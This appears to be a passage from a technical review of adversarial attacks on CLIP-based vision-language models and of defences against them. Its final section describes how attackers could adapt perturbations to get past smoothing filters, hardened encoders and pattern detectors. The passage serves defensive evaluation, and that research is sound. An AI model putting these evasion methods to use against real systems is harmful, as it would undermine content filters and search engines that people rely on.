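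Huang and colleagues suggest that the L2 perturbations and patches succeed because the encoders were trained only against L-infinity attacks. But the three kinds of perturbation differ in strength. A patch can completely replace the pixels it covers, and the L2 attack has no fixed cap on any single colour value, so the encoders may be failing because the changes are larger, not because they are of a different kind. Rescaling the L2 perturbation to the same Euclidean length as the L-infinity one would show which explanation is right. Either way, these encoders don't protect a search engine against X-Transfer's patches.

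Poor transfer probably also explains part of the low L-infinity figures. On ImageNet, a white-box, sample-specific attack at 4/255 lowers FARE-2's accuracy from 74.2% to 16.6%, a relative fall of 78%. X-Transfer is allowed to change each colour value three times as much, but the corresponding fall is only 5.9%. A shared pattern will be weaker than one fitted to each image, but X-Transfer also had only ordinary encoders as surrogates. A universal perturbation computed on FARE-2 itself would show how much protection remains when the attack doesn't have to transfer.

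The value of fine-tuning depends on how many images carry a perturbation. On the Stanford Cars dataset, the original ViT-L/14 classifies 77.9% of unaltered images correctly, FARE-2 70.5% and TeCoA-2 50.1%. Suppose the original encoder loses 64.6% of its accuracy to X-Transfer, the average for ordinary encoders on this dataset, while FARE-2 loses 4.5% and TeCoA-2 loses 4.2%. FARE-2 would then be more accurate overall than the original only if at least 16% of the images carried the perturbation, and TeCoA-2 only if at least 58% did. On STL10, where fine-tuning lowers accuracy much less, the same calculation gives thresholds of 1.5% and 6%.

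This rough calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A content filter that fails whenever an attacker wants it to may be worse than one that makes more random mistakes. But the calculation shows why developers might not use a hardened encoder for tasks where attacks are rare.

### Correcting embeddings, tuning prompts and watching for queries

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu, 2026) divides defences into those that change how the model is trained, those that update its weights as unlabelled attacked images arrive, and those that leave it unchanged and alter the input or its embedding. The first kind needs the most computing power and may not work against every attack. The second is more flexible but makes each use of the model slower and more complicated.

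*T-VSS* (2026) argues for lightweight defences that work while the model is in use, because adversarial training typically needs labelled data, repeated attacks and compute-intensive retraining. FARE is a partial exception, as it uses no labels and takes a tiny fraction of the compute used for the original training. The objection applies much more strongly to *Double Visual Defense* than to FARE.

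If a universal perturbation moves every image's embedding in the same direction, the defender could remove that direction from the embeddings. In the earlier three-dimensional example, deleting the third coordinate restores both image embeddings exactly, however far the perturbation has shifted them. But it also reduces the embedding of any image that really belongs with the third caption to zero.

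The idea works less well if the perturbation acts as a dominant feature, because little of the original embedding may be left to recover. So the open question of how universal perturbations move CLIP's embeddings also matters for defence.

Adversarial prompt tuning, which *T-VSS* lists among the training-based methods, learns a few extra input vectors and leaves the encoder's weights unchanged. If these vectors go into the text encoder, the defence can learn label embeddings that respond less to the perturbation. But it can't repair the image embedding, so a large VLM that uses only CLIP's image encoder would gain nothing from it.

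Ishmam and colleagues tested two defences designed for attackers who send a model many queries. One adds random noise to make the replies less informative. The other, Blacklight, looks for series of suspiciously similar queries. These are the success rates on Mantis-CLIP with the Mantis-Eval benchmark:

| Attack | No defence | Random noise | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP | 73.4% | 70.2% | 69.2% |
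| X-Transfer | 52.8% | 56.3% | 20.2% |

Neither attack needs replies from the victim, so neither defence addresses how the attacks work. The defences' small effects on LAMP are therefore unsurprising. The slight rise for X-Transfer under random noise may occur because the noise itself causes wrong answers, which this study counts as successes.

X-Transfer's drop under Blacklight is harder to explain. If Blacklight recognised the recurring pattern, it should have caught LAMP, which also reuses its perturbations. The number of images flagged for each attack and the number of false alarms on ordinary images would show whether Blacklight detected anything.

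### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence that stops existing perturbations may fail against one made with the defence in mind. If $D$ is the cleaning step, an adaptive attacker includes it in the optimisation:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb E_x\,L\big(f(D(x+\delta))\big).$$

An attacker can easily include smoothing in the optimization, because each smoothed pixel is a weighted average of nearby pixels and gradients can be computed through it. Suppose a perturbation has vertical stripes one pixel wide that alternate between +12 and −12. Averaging over blocks of 3 × 3 pixels reduces the stripes to a strength of 4, at which C-PGC already worked poorly. Stripes ten pixels wide keep their full strength except near the edges. The attacker can therefore switch to coarser patterns, which gradient optimization will produce without any special design. If the cleaning step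 is random, the attacker can average the gradient over several random draws, as universal attacks already do over images.

Fang and colleagues don't describe adapting their attack to the defences they test, so the success rates of around 30% on ALBEF after smoothing or NRP are better treated as a lower limit on what an informed attacker could achieve. An adaptive attack might still fail, since restricting the pattern to coarse shapes leaves fewer options. Retraining C-PGC's image generator with the smoothing in place could settle this.

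The experiments in *Robust CLIP* show that a defence that looks perfect against transferred perturbations can lose most of its value once the attacker has the hardened encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images using OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, then gave them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the original encoder and 115.9 with the hardened encoder, FARE-2, as good as on unaltered images. When the attacker computed the perturbations on LLaVA with FARE-2 in place, the score fell to 31.0. Both attacks capped perturbations at 4/255.

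In a separate test, Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write a text of the attacker's choice, running the attack for 10,000 steps because it was much less successful with 500. With the original encoder, the attack succeeded every time. At 4/255, it succeeded in 2.0% of cases with FARE-2 and never with FARE-4. This is good evidence for FARE because the attacker knew the encoder and had plenty of computing time, though the test covered only 25 images for each of six texts.

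An attacker could easily adapt X-Transfer to the hardened encoders. They are public, so the attacker could add them to the pool of surrogates, and the selection rule would select them often because they are hard to fool. The resulting perturbation might work less well on ordinary encoders, since a perturbation of limited size would have to fool both kinds. None of the pools that Huang and colleagues used contains a hardened encoder.

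Detection faces the same problem. An attacker who knows which patterns a detector recognises can penalise similarity to them during optimisation, or make a hundred patterns and use each on only a few images. The second option also makes it harder for the defender to recover a pattern by averaging. But the attacker must then produce and manage many patterns, which loses part of the advantage of a universal perturbation. At HRA's speed, a hundred patterns would take about 15 hours.
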